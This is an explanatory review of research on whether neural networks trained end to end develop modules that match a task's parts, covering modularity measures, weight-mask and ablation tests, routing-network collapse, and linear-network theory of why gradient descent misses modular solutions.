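# Do neural networks trained end to end learn modules that match the structure of the task?

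## What it means for a module to match part of a task

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, and the weighted connections between them. Each neuron multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result. The weights determine what the network computes, and training adjusts them to improve its performance on a task.

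A module is a part of a neural network that may do a distinct job. Some designers build modules in as separate blocks of neurons. Other researchers start with a monolithic network, which has no built-in divisions, and look for modules after training. Many tasks also have parts, such as several rules, several unrelated inputs, or a step that recurs in different places. Modules match a task when each module corresponds to one part of it, which researchers often call alignment. Researchers disagree about whether a network develops this match when it learns only from the error of its final answer, and about what to do if it doesn't.

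### One task, three solutions

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used a simple arithmetic task. A network receives two two-digit numbers and a flag that specifies addition or multiplication, and it must return the last two digits of the answer. For 37 and 48, the correct output is 85 for addition and 76 for multiplication, since the product is 1,776. Ten input neurons encode each of the four digits, with exactly one of the ten active, and two more encode the flag, for a total of 42 inputs. Twenty output neurons encode the answer.

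The usual way to find the weights is end-to-end training. An example passes through the whole network, and the difference between the output and the correct answer gives an error, L. The chain rule of calculus then yields, for every weight w, the rate at which L would change if w changed. The training procedure moves all the weights together a small step downhill,

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step, and then repeats the process with further examples. *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation* (2021), a survey of the alternatives, describes each step as a forward pass through the entire model followed by a backward pass through the entire model.

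The error L depends only on the final answer, not on whether different neurons compute sums and products. A designer may lay out two blocks in the hope that each will learn one operation, but Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, points out that end-to-end training does not take any such plan into account. Nothing forces a module to learn its intended role, or to learn only that role.

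Suppose the neurons between input and output form two equal blocks, A and B. After training, A might add and B might multiply, with a switch that uses the flag to choose between them. In networks with built-in modules, this switch is called a router. A might instead do both operations while B contributes nothing, which is called collapse. It is also possible that neither block specializes, because every neuron takes part in both sums and products and only their joint activity represents the answer.

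All of these networks output 85 and 76. Their errors are equally close to zero, so the slopes ∂L/∂w are also close to zero, and gradient descent does little to move any network from its solution to another. Only the network with one block per operation matches the task, and it is no more accurate than the others.

Real networks can also produce the same output with very different internal organisation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a system in which people collaboratively breed images, each produced by a small network. The other learned the image by gradient descent. Both networks turn a pixel's coordinates into its colour, so the activity of each hidden neuron can be viewed as a picture, and these inner pictures differed radically between the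 two networks. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) varied single weights in such a pair. Changing one weight in the bred network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while changing weights in the trained network tends to distort the image incoherently. One toy image and one selected weight don't show how common disorderly organisation is, but they do show that good output doesn't guarantee good organisation.

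Whether modules match parts of a task also depends on how the task is divided, which is partly a matter of choice. Adding two-digit numbers can be treated as one operation or divided into the units, the carry and the tens. A network could have a separate module for each arithmetic operation but no separate modules for these smaller parts. Csordás and colleagues therefore allow for modules at several levels of detail. Some tasks also have competing descriptions. Lehman and Stanley observe that the function y = |x|, seen only between −1 and 1, could equally be part of a repeating triangle wave.

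In other tasks, it is clearer what a matching module would be. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses a task that consists of four independent functions of the inputs. A network that matches this structure should compute the four functions separately from input to output. The add-or-multiply network has no such clean division, because both operations use the same input digits and output neurons.

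### Wiring and work

"Modularity" can mean two different properties, and a network can have one without the other. A network is structurally modular if its neurons form groups with dense connections inside each group and sparse connections between groups. A module is functionally specialised if it serves only one part of the task.

For wiring there is a standard measure, which comes from the study of social and biological networks. It cannot simply count the connections between groups. As Newman (2006), in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains, putting everything into one group would bring that count to zero and reveal nothing. What matters is whether there are fewer connections between groups than chance would produce. Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, had already expressed this as a single number:

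Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

Here eᵢᵢ is the share of all connections that have both ends in group i, and aᵢ is the share of all connection ends that are in group i. If connections were placed without regard to the groups, a share aᵢ² of them would have both ends in group i. Q is therefore the share of connections inside groups minus the share expected by chance. A Q of 0 means the share inside groups is no higher than chance would produce.

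The two blocks of the example make the formula concrete. Let every neuron connect to all the neurons in its own block, and let a fraction p of the possible connections between the blocks exist. The share of connections inside blocks is then 1/(1 + p), and chance alone would put half of them there, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Béna and Goodman (2025) use this expression to calculate the modularity, Q, of their two-module networks in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. With a tenth of the possible cross-connections, 91% of all connections lie within the modules and Q is 0.41. With all of the cross-connections, Q is 0. Removing every cross-connection raises Q only to 0.5, because the maximum for g equal-sized groups is 1 − 1/g.

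A raw value of Q therefore means little on its own. Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong community structure typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, but *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) warns that the highest attainable Q usually rises with the size of the network. Random graphs can also score very high, so a fair comparison is between a network and a random graph of the same size.

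A deeper limitation is that Q counts connections without measuring what passes along them. Two connections whose effects cancel out still count as links between groups. Suppose block A handled both operations when the first number was even, and block B handled both when it was odd. The blocks could be almost separate, with Q near its maximum, but neither would specialise in adding or multiplying. Béna and Goodman find that structural modularity does not in general guarantee specialisation, even in networks built to favour it.

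### Testing what a module does

Function is harder to define. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) calls the definition and measurement of modularity an open problem. Researchers mostly rely on three kinds of test.

One test is to read information out of a module. The researcher freezes the trained network, then trains a small extra network to predict some intermediate result, say the sum of the two numbers, from the activity of block A alone. If the prediction succeeds, the information is present in A, but A did not necessarily compute it. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found this problem in modules that each received an image of a digit. A retrained read-out could recognise the digits very well even when the weights inside the module were random, because the module's activity still held so much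 of the original image. They therefore forced the activity through a bottleneck of five neurons, which could carry the identity of a digit but little else about the image.

Ablation is a more direct test, in which researchers switch off part of the network and see which abilities suffer. If block A adds and block B multiplies, silencing A should impair addition but not multiplication, and silencing B should do the reverse. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, and *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes it as neuroscience's gold standard for establishing modularity. Both ablations are needed because multiplication could be the more fragile operation. Damage almost anywhere would then hurt multiplication more than addition, and a single ablation would look like evidence of a multiplication module. In a collapsed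 network, silencing the block that performs both operations ruins both, and silencing the idle block harms neither. If both operations are spread over all the neurons, silencing either block should damage both. However, Saha and colleagues also ablate subspaces, which are patterns of joint activity across many neurons, and these can separate the operations even when individual neurons do not.

The remaining test uses a weight mask. Csordás and colleagues freeze the trained weights and learn which to keep and which to set to zero, so that those kept still perform one chosen operation. A penalty on keeping weights removes those the operation does not need. The mask can only keep or remove a weight, because one that could rescale weights might construct a new function instead of isolating the existing one. Some of that risk remains, since masking can yield high-performing sub-networks even in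 random networks, as Béna and Goodman note in their 2021 paper. They therefore checked that masks worked substantially better on trained networks.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to nearly perfect accuracy on the add-or-multiply task, then applied masks for the two operations. The masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, roughly as one would expect for operations that share their inputs and outputs. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which by itself accounts for part of the low overlap.

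They then tested each masked network on the operation that its mask had not been trained on. A plain feedforward network tended to ignore the flag and perform the operation that the mask had preserved, so the addition mask left something like a working adder. An LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several time steps, tended to produce invalid outputs. Csordás and colleagues take this as a sign that the LSTM's two operations were more intertwined. Both types of network had learned the task, and the difference between them did not show in their accuracy on it.

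### Why people want a match

Modules that match parts of a task are appealing largely for the same reasons as modules in ordinary engineering. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) lists these advantages of modular systems: faults are easier to locate and fix, and new functions can be added without disturbing the old ones. If a network used separate weights for sums and products, an engineer could retrain a faulty multiplier without affecting addition, and someone inspecting the network would know which weights to examine for each operation.

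Saving training data depends on reusing modules, which is a separate property from specialisation. Csordás and colleagues give the example of a network that must compute both a × b and (c + d) × e. A single shared multiplier would learn from all the examples, while two separate multipliers would each learn only from their own share. The shared multiplier would also train on a wider range of numbers, because c + d can be larger than a or b, and that should help it with products it has not seen. A network can have specialised modules without reusing them if it learns the same operation separately in two places.

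Amer and Maul also mention drawbacks of modules. They require extra design choices, such as how many modules to have and how large to make them, and it is hard to divide a problem into meaningful parts when nobody understands it well, which is usually the case with problems people give to neural networks.

A module that matches part of a task does not necessarily bring benefits such as less forgetting; experiments have to show them. Csordás and colleagues found some separation between adding and multiplying but cautioned that it might be too weak to keep new learning from interfering with old. Lehman and Stanley found that their well-organised networks forget less in small experiments, but that this advantage depends on the new material. Training can still break a network's organisation if it conflicts with that organisation or departs too far from what the network already does.

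Kumar and colleagues suspect that conventional training usually splits up and entangles a network's functions. Saha and colleagues, however, find separable functions in ordinary networks whose individual neurons look thoroughly mixed. To encourage specialisation, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, change the training objective so that modules compete for inputs. Béna and Goodman get specialisation by limiting the available neurons and connections.

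## The case that end-to-end training misses the task's structure

Changing the training objective or restricting the network is worthwhile only if ordinary training misses the task's structure. Evidence that it does built up between 2018 and 2022. In early studies, researchers gave networks modules and a router and found that most of the modules went unused. Csordás and colleagues studied networks without built-in modules in a paper released in 2020 and published in 2021 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. For *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) returned to built-in modules, training about 20,000 networks on tasks whose parts they had written themselves.

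### Early reports of collapse

An ordinary network could in theory learn to devote groups of neurons to different sub-tasks, but Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues wrote in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) that "in practice this appears not to be the case". They worked with routing networks, in which a router picks a module, applies it to the input, and uses the result to pick the next module. The router and the modules learn at the same time, and each depends on the other. The router cannot learn which modules are useful until they have learned something, and the modules cannot specialize until the router sends them consistent inputs.

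This deadlock can end in collapse. Suppose the data points lie along two straight lines, and each module can fit one line. At the start every module fits badly, but one happens to fit slightly better than the others. The router sends it most of the points, and training on them improves it, which makes the router choose it even more often. The favoured module ends up fitting a compromise between the two lines. Switching to another module would raise the error, because the others have had almost no training. *Modular Networks* (Kirsch, Kunze and Barber, 2018) described this self-reinforcing effect as a known problem in earlier work.

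Rosenbaum and colleagues tested routing on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, arranged in groups of five. The researchers treated each group as a separate task. Routing worked when the router received a label identifying the task. When a single router received only the image, accuracy was close to chance. Giving each layer its own router helped some training methods, but accuracy stayed about 30% below that of the networks with task labels.

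In another design, a router sorted the images into groups and handed each group to its own sub-router. All but two of the training methods collapsed completely, yet accuracy was as good as that of a network with no routing, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse. But Kirsch and colleagues found that their collapsed models fitted the data less well than the others.

A router that can send every example down a different path may also overfit, splitting the data into tiny groups and fitting the noise in each. Rosenbaum and colleagues concluded that routing networks often need structure from outside, such as task labels or a carefully chosen order of training examples.

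These experiments are an imperfect test of end-to-end training because Rosenbaum and colleagues mostly trained the router by reinforcement learning. The router made all-or-nothing choices, which gradient descent cannot train directly. The router also collapsed when trained with two approximations that let gradients pass through its choices, but the researchers did not search extensively for good training settings. A better test needs a router that gradient descent can adjust directly and a task whose parts are known exactly.

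### Four ways to divide the same work

Mittal and colleagues built such a test. For each example they draw a rule c at random from R equally likely rules, and two numbers x₁ and x₂ from a normal distribution. The correct answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

where every rule has its own fixed pair of coefficients α and β. If rule 1 has the coefficients 2 and 1, and rule 2 has −1 and 3, then the inputs 1 and 2 give 4 under rule 1 and 5 under rule 2. The network receives the two numbers and the identity of the rule, so it never has to guess which rule applies. In a classification version it only has to predict whether y is positive or negative.

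This task suits a plain feedforward network. Mittal and colleagues wrote two more families of rules for other architectures. For attention, the central mechanism in transformers, a rule determines which two other items in a sequence to look up and how to combine their contents. For recurrent networks, a rule determines how to update a running state, and a different rule can apply at each step.

They then compared four networks of roughly equal size. In the three with modules, each module m produces its own answer ŷ_m, and the final output is a weighted sum of these answers, Σ p_m ŷ_m. The weights p_m add to 1.

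| Network | Output | What sets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | f(x, c) | No modules |
| Modular | Σ p_m ŷ_m | Learned from the numbers and the rule |
| Modular-op | Σ p_m ŷ_m | Learned from the rule alone |
| GT-Modular | Σ p_m ŷ_m | Fixed by hand: module 1 for rule 1, and so on |

"GT" stands for ground truth. GT-Modular matches the task perfectly because the researchers made the assignment themselves, and the model learns only the contents of the modules.

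Comparing Monolithic with Modular shows how much built-in modules help when the model has to learn which module to use for each input. Comparing Modular with Modular-op shows how much the numbers x₁ and x₂, which are irrelevant to the choice of module, impair routing. Comparing Modular-op with GT-Modular shows how much performance is lost when the router receives only the relevant information but still has to learn how to use it.

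Mittal and colleagues prove by construction that, given enough capacity, Monolithic can compute anything Modular can, Modular can compute anything Modular-op can, and Modular-op can compute anything GT-Modular can. For instance, Modular-op becomes GT-Modular if its router copies the rule's identity into the weights. So if Modular-op does worse than GT-Modular, training failed to find the matching solution, even though it was available.

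The number of rules was 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and the number of modules always equaled the number of rules. This makes a match easy to define, but it also means that training did not have to determine how many modules were needed. The experiments covered five network sizes, regression and classification versions, five random draws of the rules and five random starting points. Counting two versions of the attention task, the total was 20,000 networks.

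Every training step used fresh examples. The two-number task used 100,000 steps of 256 examples each, so no network could succeed by memorising. With this much data, the experiment could not show whether modules help when data are scarce, which is one of the main reasons for wanting them.

### Scoring the match

For every rule, Mittal and colleagues record the average weight that each module receives. With two rules and two modules, the result might be:

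- rule 1: 0.9 for module 1 and 0.1 for module 2
- rule 2: 0.3 for module 1 and 0.7 for module 2

Collapse-Worst looks at the least used module. If p(m) is the average weight of module m over all the rules, then

Collapse-Worst = 1 − R × (the smallest p(m)).

The score is 0 when all modules have the same average weight and 1 when some module is never active. In the example, module 1 has an average weight of (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6 and module 2 has 0.4, so Collapse-Worst is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

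Low collapse does not imply specialisation. A router that always gave both modules a weight of 0.5 would score 0 on Collapse-Worst, though neither module would specialise in either rule. The Alignment score therefore measures how far the table of weights is from the nearest one-to-one assignment. Such an assignment has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Despite the name, a lower score is better. In the example, the nearest assignment gives rule 1 to module 1 and rule 2 to module 2. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8, compared with 3.2 for the opposite assignment. The researchers then normalise the smaller total.

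Inverse Mutual Information asks how much one could learn about the rule from knowing which module was active:

Inverse Mutual Information = 1 − (1/log R) Σ p(m, r) log [ p(m, r) / (p(m) p(r)) ],

where p(m, r) is the joint probability of module m and rule r, and the sum runs over all pairs. The score is 0 if the module reveals the rule completely and 1 if it reveals nothing. Each rule in the example has probability 0.5, so the four joint probabilities are 0.45, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35. With logarithms to base 2, the sum is 0.263 − 0.100 − 0.150 + 0.283, or about 0.30. Since log₂ 2 is 1, the score is about 0.70.

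That is a severe verdict on a router that gives each rule a clear favourite. The table compares it with three simpler cases.

| Weights for rule 1; rule 2 | Collapse-Worst | Distance to nearest assignment, before normalising | Inverse Mutual Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0); (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1); (0.3, 0.7) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| (0.5, 0.5); (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0); (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

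### What the networks learned

Mittal and colleagues compared the networks' performance on each task, averaged over five starting points. GT-Modular was best on 61.4% of tasks, Modular-op on 20.5%, Monolithic on 10.8% and Modular on 7.3%. Without GT-Modular and Modular-op, which had help with routing, Modular was better on 59.6% of tasks and Monolithic on 40.4%. Modular ranked last among the four because on most tasks where it beat Monolithic, GT-Modular or Modular-op beat them both.

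These percentages count wins, and the margin between Modular and Monolithic was often small. They also average over very different tasks. On the classification version of the two-number task, Modular beat Monolithic in about 90% of comparisons when the test examples resembled the training examples. On the regression version of the attention task, the two were nearly even.

Monolithic often did about as well as the modular networks, and sometimes better, when there were only a few rules. With many rules, GT-Modular, whose modules were assigned by hand, had a substantial advantage, and networks that learned their own modules gained little of it. GT-Modular also learned faster. The same pattern held on tests with larger input values or different sequence lengths, although Mittal and colleagues point out that performance on these tests often tracked performance on familiar data.

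The match scores worsened in the same way. Learned routers specialised more than random weights would, but both collapse and poor specialisation increased with the number of rules. Modular-op did slightly better than Modular, so irrelevant inputs were part of the problem. Modular-op was still far from a perfect match, even though its router only had to copy the rule's identity. This result is the strongest evidence against the idea that a modular design is enough.

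With few rules, a poor match reduces performance so little partly because every module receives the identity of the rule along with the numbers, so one module can carry out several rules. Mittal and colleagues give an example with four modules and four rules, in which one module is never active and another covers two rules. Such a network can still produce correct answers.

The result may not generalise far, because the rules are synthetic and simple, and all the learned routers blend the modules instead of picking one. In an early version of the paper, Mittal and colleagues also say that they did not tune the training settings, because of the computation required, and used generic ones that seemed to work decently. Better settings might have produced a better match. The experiments therefore show that ordinary training often misses an available solution, but they do not show that this is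 inevitable.

Mittal and colleagues conclude that modular networks need a further push to specialise, and suggest penalising uneven use of modules and changing the learning-rate schedule. Researchers are still looking for ways to provide that push. In August 2026 Rossigneux and Haroun cautioned that the controlled experiments behind their competition method do not establish that computation is modular across a whole network.

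### Finding modules that nobody built

A network without built-in modules has no router weights to tabulate, so Csordás and colleagues look for divisions in the connections instead. They use weight masks to test for both specialisation and reuse.

To train a mask, they give each frozen weight wᵢ a score lᵢ. The probability of keeping the weight is

σ(lᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ)),

which starts at 0.9. At every step, random draws turn these probabilities into a definite choice bᵢ, which is 1 for "keep" and 0 for "remove". The network then runs on examples of one sub-task with the weights bᵢwᵢ, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to reduce

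(error on the sub-task) + α Σ lᵢ.

A jump from 0 to 1 has no usable slope, so the backward pass treats each choice as the smooth value it came from. The penalty α Σ lᵢ pushes every score lᵢ down, and the final mask keeps each weight whose probability is above one half.

The results depend heavily on α, the strength of the penalty. If it is too weak, the mask keeps unnecessary weights, and operations seem to share more weights than they do. If it is too strong, the mask removes weights that the operation needs. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the whole task, raising α until performance started to drop, then lowering it slightly. They also trained pairs of masks for the same sub-task with different random draws. On average, 93% of the weights kept by at least one mask in a pair were kept by both.

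A mask shows which weights are enough for an operation. To test whether other operations also need those weights, Csordás and colleagues ablate them by inverting the mask, which keeps only the weights it had removed.

### Different operations, partly separate weights

On the add-or-multiply task, the researchers had used masks to find some separation between the operations, but inverting the masks showed that this separation was limited. After they removed the addition weights from a feedforward network, accuracy fell to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. Removing the multiplication weights reduced accuracy to 20% on addition and 17% on multiplication. In the LSTM, removing either set of weights left accuracy below 10% on both operations. Both networks showed some specialisation, the feedforward network more than the LSTM, but neither contained independent modules for addition and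 multiplication.

Image classifiers showed a clearer division. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained masks on only nine of the classes. They left the output connections of the tenth class in place, so any drop in accuracy had to come from the layers that detect visual features. In a small convolutional network, accuracy fell by 40 to 60% on the omitted class and changed little on the others. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, the drop approached 100% for some classes.

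This surprised the researchers, since such networks are usually thought to rely heavily on shared features. Without the weights exclusive to airplanes, the network classified airplanes as birds or ships, which makes sense because those also tend to appear against a blue background. But the experiment may overstate how separate the classes' weights are. During mask training, every answer of "airplane" was an error, so removing weights that favoured that answer could reduce the loss, even if other classes also used some of them a little.

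### The same operation, learned twice

Reuse was much rarer. In the double-addition task, a network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and must output the last two digits of both a + b and c + d. The two sums have separate input and output neurons, but the operation is identical. One adder in the hidden layers could handle both pairs if the network learned to route each pair to it and send each result to the correct output neurons. The researchers presented the pairs to the feedforward network one at a time so that the pairs would not compete for the same neurons.

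The feedforward network and the LSTM each learned separate adders for a + b and c + d. Removing the weights for a + b left the feedforward network 20% accurate on that sum and 94% accurate on c + d. The LSTM was left 2% accurate on a + b and 100% accurate on c + d. Removing the weights for c + d instead gave nearly the same results with the two sums swapped.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the masks can detect sharing. They copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks then found almost complete sharing in those layers.

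In a further experiment, the researchers left the input and output layers whole and removed only the hidden weights that a mask had kept. Accuracy stayed at around 90% on both sums. The network seemed to contain several overlapping ways of adding, and a mask had picked out one of them. A mask can therefore identify weights that are sufficient for an operation without identifying all the weights that could perform it.

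Learning two separate adders is a failure if the task is one operation used twice, but it matches the task's structure if the task is two unrelated problems that share a network. The add-or-multiply task offers a more informative comparison, because its two different operations shared inputs and outputs and their weights overlapped, whereas the two additions here had separate inputs and outputs and used separate weights. In these networks, weight sharing depended more on whether operations used the same inputs and outputs than on whether the operations were the same.

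The next test, permuted MNIST, made reuse even easier. In this series of tasks, a network recognises handwritten digits whose pixels have been shuffled, with a different fixed shuffle for each task. A new first layer could undo the shuffle, and the later layers could all stay the same. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on eleven shuffles in turn, froze the weights that each task used, and gave every task a fresh first layer. Each task shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier tasks while free weights remained, and substantial sharing began only when they ran out.

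The network could reuse weights. When the researchers started each new mask strongly biased toward the old weights, sharing in the later layers rose considerably. But this required knowing in advance which weights were worth reusing, and in most real problems nobody knows that.

Failure to reuse weights could also explain why networks struggle with systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In the SCAN benchmark, a network must translate artificial commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. In one version, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, but contain other verbs in many combinations, including with "twice". Networks trained on these data usually fail on "jump twice".

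Networks might fail on "jump twice" because they never learned a general rule for "twice", or because they learned one but did not recognise "jump" as a verb it applies to. To separate these explanations, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on the full range of commands, including combinations with "jump". They then trained a mask on data without those combinations. If the network had a single rule for "twice", the mask would keep it because the other verbs require it, and "jump twice" should still work.

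Accuracy on the new combinations dropped sharply in both networks, although it stayed higher than in networks trained only on the restricted data. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask removed almost half the weights that produce JUMP. Csordás and colleagues infer that the network had learned to recognise particular patterns of words that call for a jump.

The inference is plausible but not conclusive. The penalty favours the smallest set of weights that can handle the restricted data, and "jump" on its own may need fewer weights than "jump" within a general rule. The mask could then damage a general rule that the network had learned. The redundant adders show that a network can contain more than one solution to the same problem.

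The same test on school-level mathematics gave a similar result. Csordás and colleagues trained transformers separately on five kinds of written problem, including differentiation, sorting and linear equations, and then trained masks on only the easy examples. Performance on the hard examples fell consistently, though the same rules govern easy and hard problems. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets also contain some easy questions.

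All these networks were small by today's standards, and the amount of sharing varied with size. Networks too small for their task shared more weights, while larger ones had room to learn the same operation more than once. Csordás and colleagues therefore rely mainly on how performance changes when they remove weights, and less on the percentage of overlap. They suspect that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights have to both carry data to the right place and transform it.

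## Why gradient descent can miss a modular solution

When several sets of weights fit the training data equally well, the set that gradient descent reaches depends on where the weights start and how training moves them. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) calculated this process exactly for a simple kind of network.

### A task with two kinds of feature

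Jarvis and colleagues use a simplified task, similar to SCAN, in which an agent must find an object. Each object is large or small, square or round, and red or blue, so there are 2³ = 8 objects. The input gives each property as +1 or −1. Jarvis and colleagues call these features compositional because the same three properties describe every object. The input also contains eight markers, one for each object's position, and exactly one is on at a time. A marker carries no information about any other object.

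The output has the same two kinds of parts. Three compositional outputs determine whether the agent turns left or right, each based on one property. Eight other outputs each represent a whole memorised behaviour for one object.

Suppose the first turn depends on size. The network could copy the size feature to that output, ignore size and look up the turn from each object's marker, or combine the two. All of these solutions give zero training error, but only the first works fully for an object whose marker never appeared in training. Jarvis and colleagues call a solution systematic if the compositional outputs depend only on the compositional inputs and if those inputs affect no other outputs.

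### Strong patterns come first

To follow the training exactly, the researchers used a deep linear network, whose neurons only add up their weighted inputs. With one hidden layer, it computes ŷ = W²W¹x, where W¹ and W² are the two tables of weights. It can represent only linear functions, but it learns nonlinearly because the two tables are multiplied together.

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, separates the statistics of the training data into independent directions. Each direction pairs a pattern in the inputs with the pattern in the outputs that accompanies it. If the weights start small, the strength π of the network's response along one direction follows the curve

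π(t) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) e^(−2λt/τ)].

Here t is training time, λ measures how strongly the input and output patterns vary together, and δ measures how much the input pattern varies. The starting strength is π₀, and τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. The response stays near π₀ for a while, rises steeply, and levels off at the correct value, λ/δ. It reaches half that value at

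t = (τ/2λ) ln(λ/(δπ₀) − 1),

so a direction with a larger λ generally takes less time.

With eight objects and markers of strength 1, three directions have λ = 9/8 and five have λ = 1/8. The three strong directions correspond to size, shape and colour. The network learns them in one ninth of the time it takes to learn the five weak ones, which distinguish individual objects.

Learning in that order does not guarantee a systematic solution, because each strong direction contains both kinds of feature. Gradient descent strengthens the weight from any input that is active while the output is wrong. Whenever the size feature indicates a large object, that object's marker is also on, so both receive credit for the first turn. The size feature is active in all eight examples and each marker in only one, so the weight from size grows eight times as fast as the weight from a marker. After training,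 size supplies 8/9 of the output and the markers supply 1/9. If the markers are twice as strong, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3.

For n properties and k sets of markers of strength r, the compositional share is

2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + kr²).

The two contributions belong to the same direction and grow in proportion, so longer training doesn't separate them. Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network never learns a systematic solution for any dataset in this family. They also simulated four other learning rules, which changed the speed of learning but led to the same final mapping. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the disorder they found in trained networks comes from pursuing a single fixed target, and they expect evolutionary algorithms that pursue one to produce the same disorder.

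The definition of "systematic" is strict, since any use of the markers counts as failure. Suppose the network trains on four objects: the large red square, the large blue circle, the small blue square and the small red circle. With markers of strength 1, its turn outputs for the other four objects are 0.8 times the correct values. If the sign alone decides between left and right, the agent still turns in the correct direction every time. How much this error matters depends on the strength of the markers and on whether the task needs exact values.

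### Three examples instead of eight

A module that received only the three properties and produced only the three turns would need much less data. The amount of data needed depends on the mapping's rank, which is the number of independent patterns in it. The full mapping has rank 8 because every object has its own marker, so the network must see all eight objects to learn it. The compositional part has rank 3, so three suitable objects are enough.

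The eight objects form four opposite pairs, such as the large red square and the small blue circle. An object's opposite has the same three numbers with their signs reversed, so it adds no new information. Three objects are enough if they come from three different pairs. There are 4 ways to choose the pairs and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to choose one object from each, which gives 32 suitable sets. There are 56 ways to choose three objects from eight, so a random choice succeeds with probability 32/56, or about 57%.

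Any five distinct objects are enough, and four fail only if they consist of two complete pairs. This is true of 6 of the 70 possible sets of four, so a random set succeeds with probability 64/70, or 91%.

A modular network's possible advantage grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten binary properties describe 1,024 objects, but a module for the compositional part of the task could learn that part from ten suitable examples. An undivided network does not get this benefit. In simulations, Jarvis and colleagues found that a linear network trained on three of eight objects generalised to the other five when the data contained only compositional features. When the data also included markers and memorised behaviours, the network generalised poorly even on the compositional outputs.

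### Dividing the network by hand

Jarvis and colleagues then gave the network separate modules. In one design, the first module produced the turns and the second produced the memorised behaviours, but both received the whole input. Progress on one set of outputs no longer implied progress on the other. However, the module for turns still received and used the markers. The equations give the same final shares as before, 8/9 from the property and 1/9 from the markers.

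If the module for turns also had to produce even one set of the memorised outputs, it behaved like the undivided network. Only the design that divided both inputs and outputs exactly learned a systematic solution. In that design, one module connected properties to turns and the other connected markers to memorised behaviours.

This success depended entirely on the designers removing the markers from the first module's input. Like the results with Mittal and colleagues' hand-assigned modules, it shows that the right division helps, but not that training can find it. The theory does not include a router or explain how one might learn to separate the two kinds of feature.

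In realistic data, the separation would be hard to specify even by hand. Jarvis and colleagues imagine a module meant to recognise red in photographs. If many of the red things in its training images are Ferraris, the module may partly learn to recognise the Ferrari logo, and would then be worse at finding a red ball.

### A check with handwritten numbers

The researchers also tested their conclusions on convolutional networks, which are nonlinear. They placed three handwritten digits side by side to form a number from 0 to 999. Each network had to produce a compositional label, with ten outputs for each digit, and a non-compositional label, with a separate output for each of the thousand numbers. One network used the same layers for both labels. The other had two parallel branches, one for each label, with half as many filters in each branch.

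The divided network reached almost zero error on the digit labels in both training and testing. The undivided network at first generalised equally well, but ended with a much larger test error on those labels. Its training error on the digits could not settle until the network had made progress on the thousand whole-number labels. Both networks generalised poorly on the whole-number labels, as expected, because the output for a number is of little use if that number was not in the training data.

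The result supports the broad idea that learning labels for whole numbers can interfere with learning digits, but it supports the linear theory less strongly. Both branches received the whole image, so the researchers had divided only the outputs. In the linear theory, dividing only the outputs does not change the final mapping for the compositional outputs, so the improvement must depend on something that linear networks lack. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that learning the whole-number labels makes the shared hidden features less useful for new combinations of digits. They did not examine whether the successful branch contained a separate module for each digit.

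### Networks that can switch

Most modular tasks require a network to apply different rules in different situations, which a linear network cannot do. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) adds this ability with gates that turn parts of a linear network on or off for each example. The researchers set the gates by hand, and gradient descent trained the weights.

Saxe and colleagues describe training as a race between paths through the network, which the most widely shared path wins. In their main task, a signal could arrive at any of several inputs and leave through any of several outputs, and the network had to transform it in the same way on every route. The network could fit the training examples with either a separate path for each route or one shared path. The shared path learns faster because examples from all the routes train it. It soon removes most of the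 error, which leaves little error for the separate paths to reduce.

With ten inputs and ten outputs, a network trained on about 40% of the routes could handle the rest. The pattern also appeared with altered images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. It required small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights also reached zero training error, but they formed separate representations for different inputs and failed on new routes.

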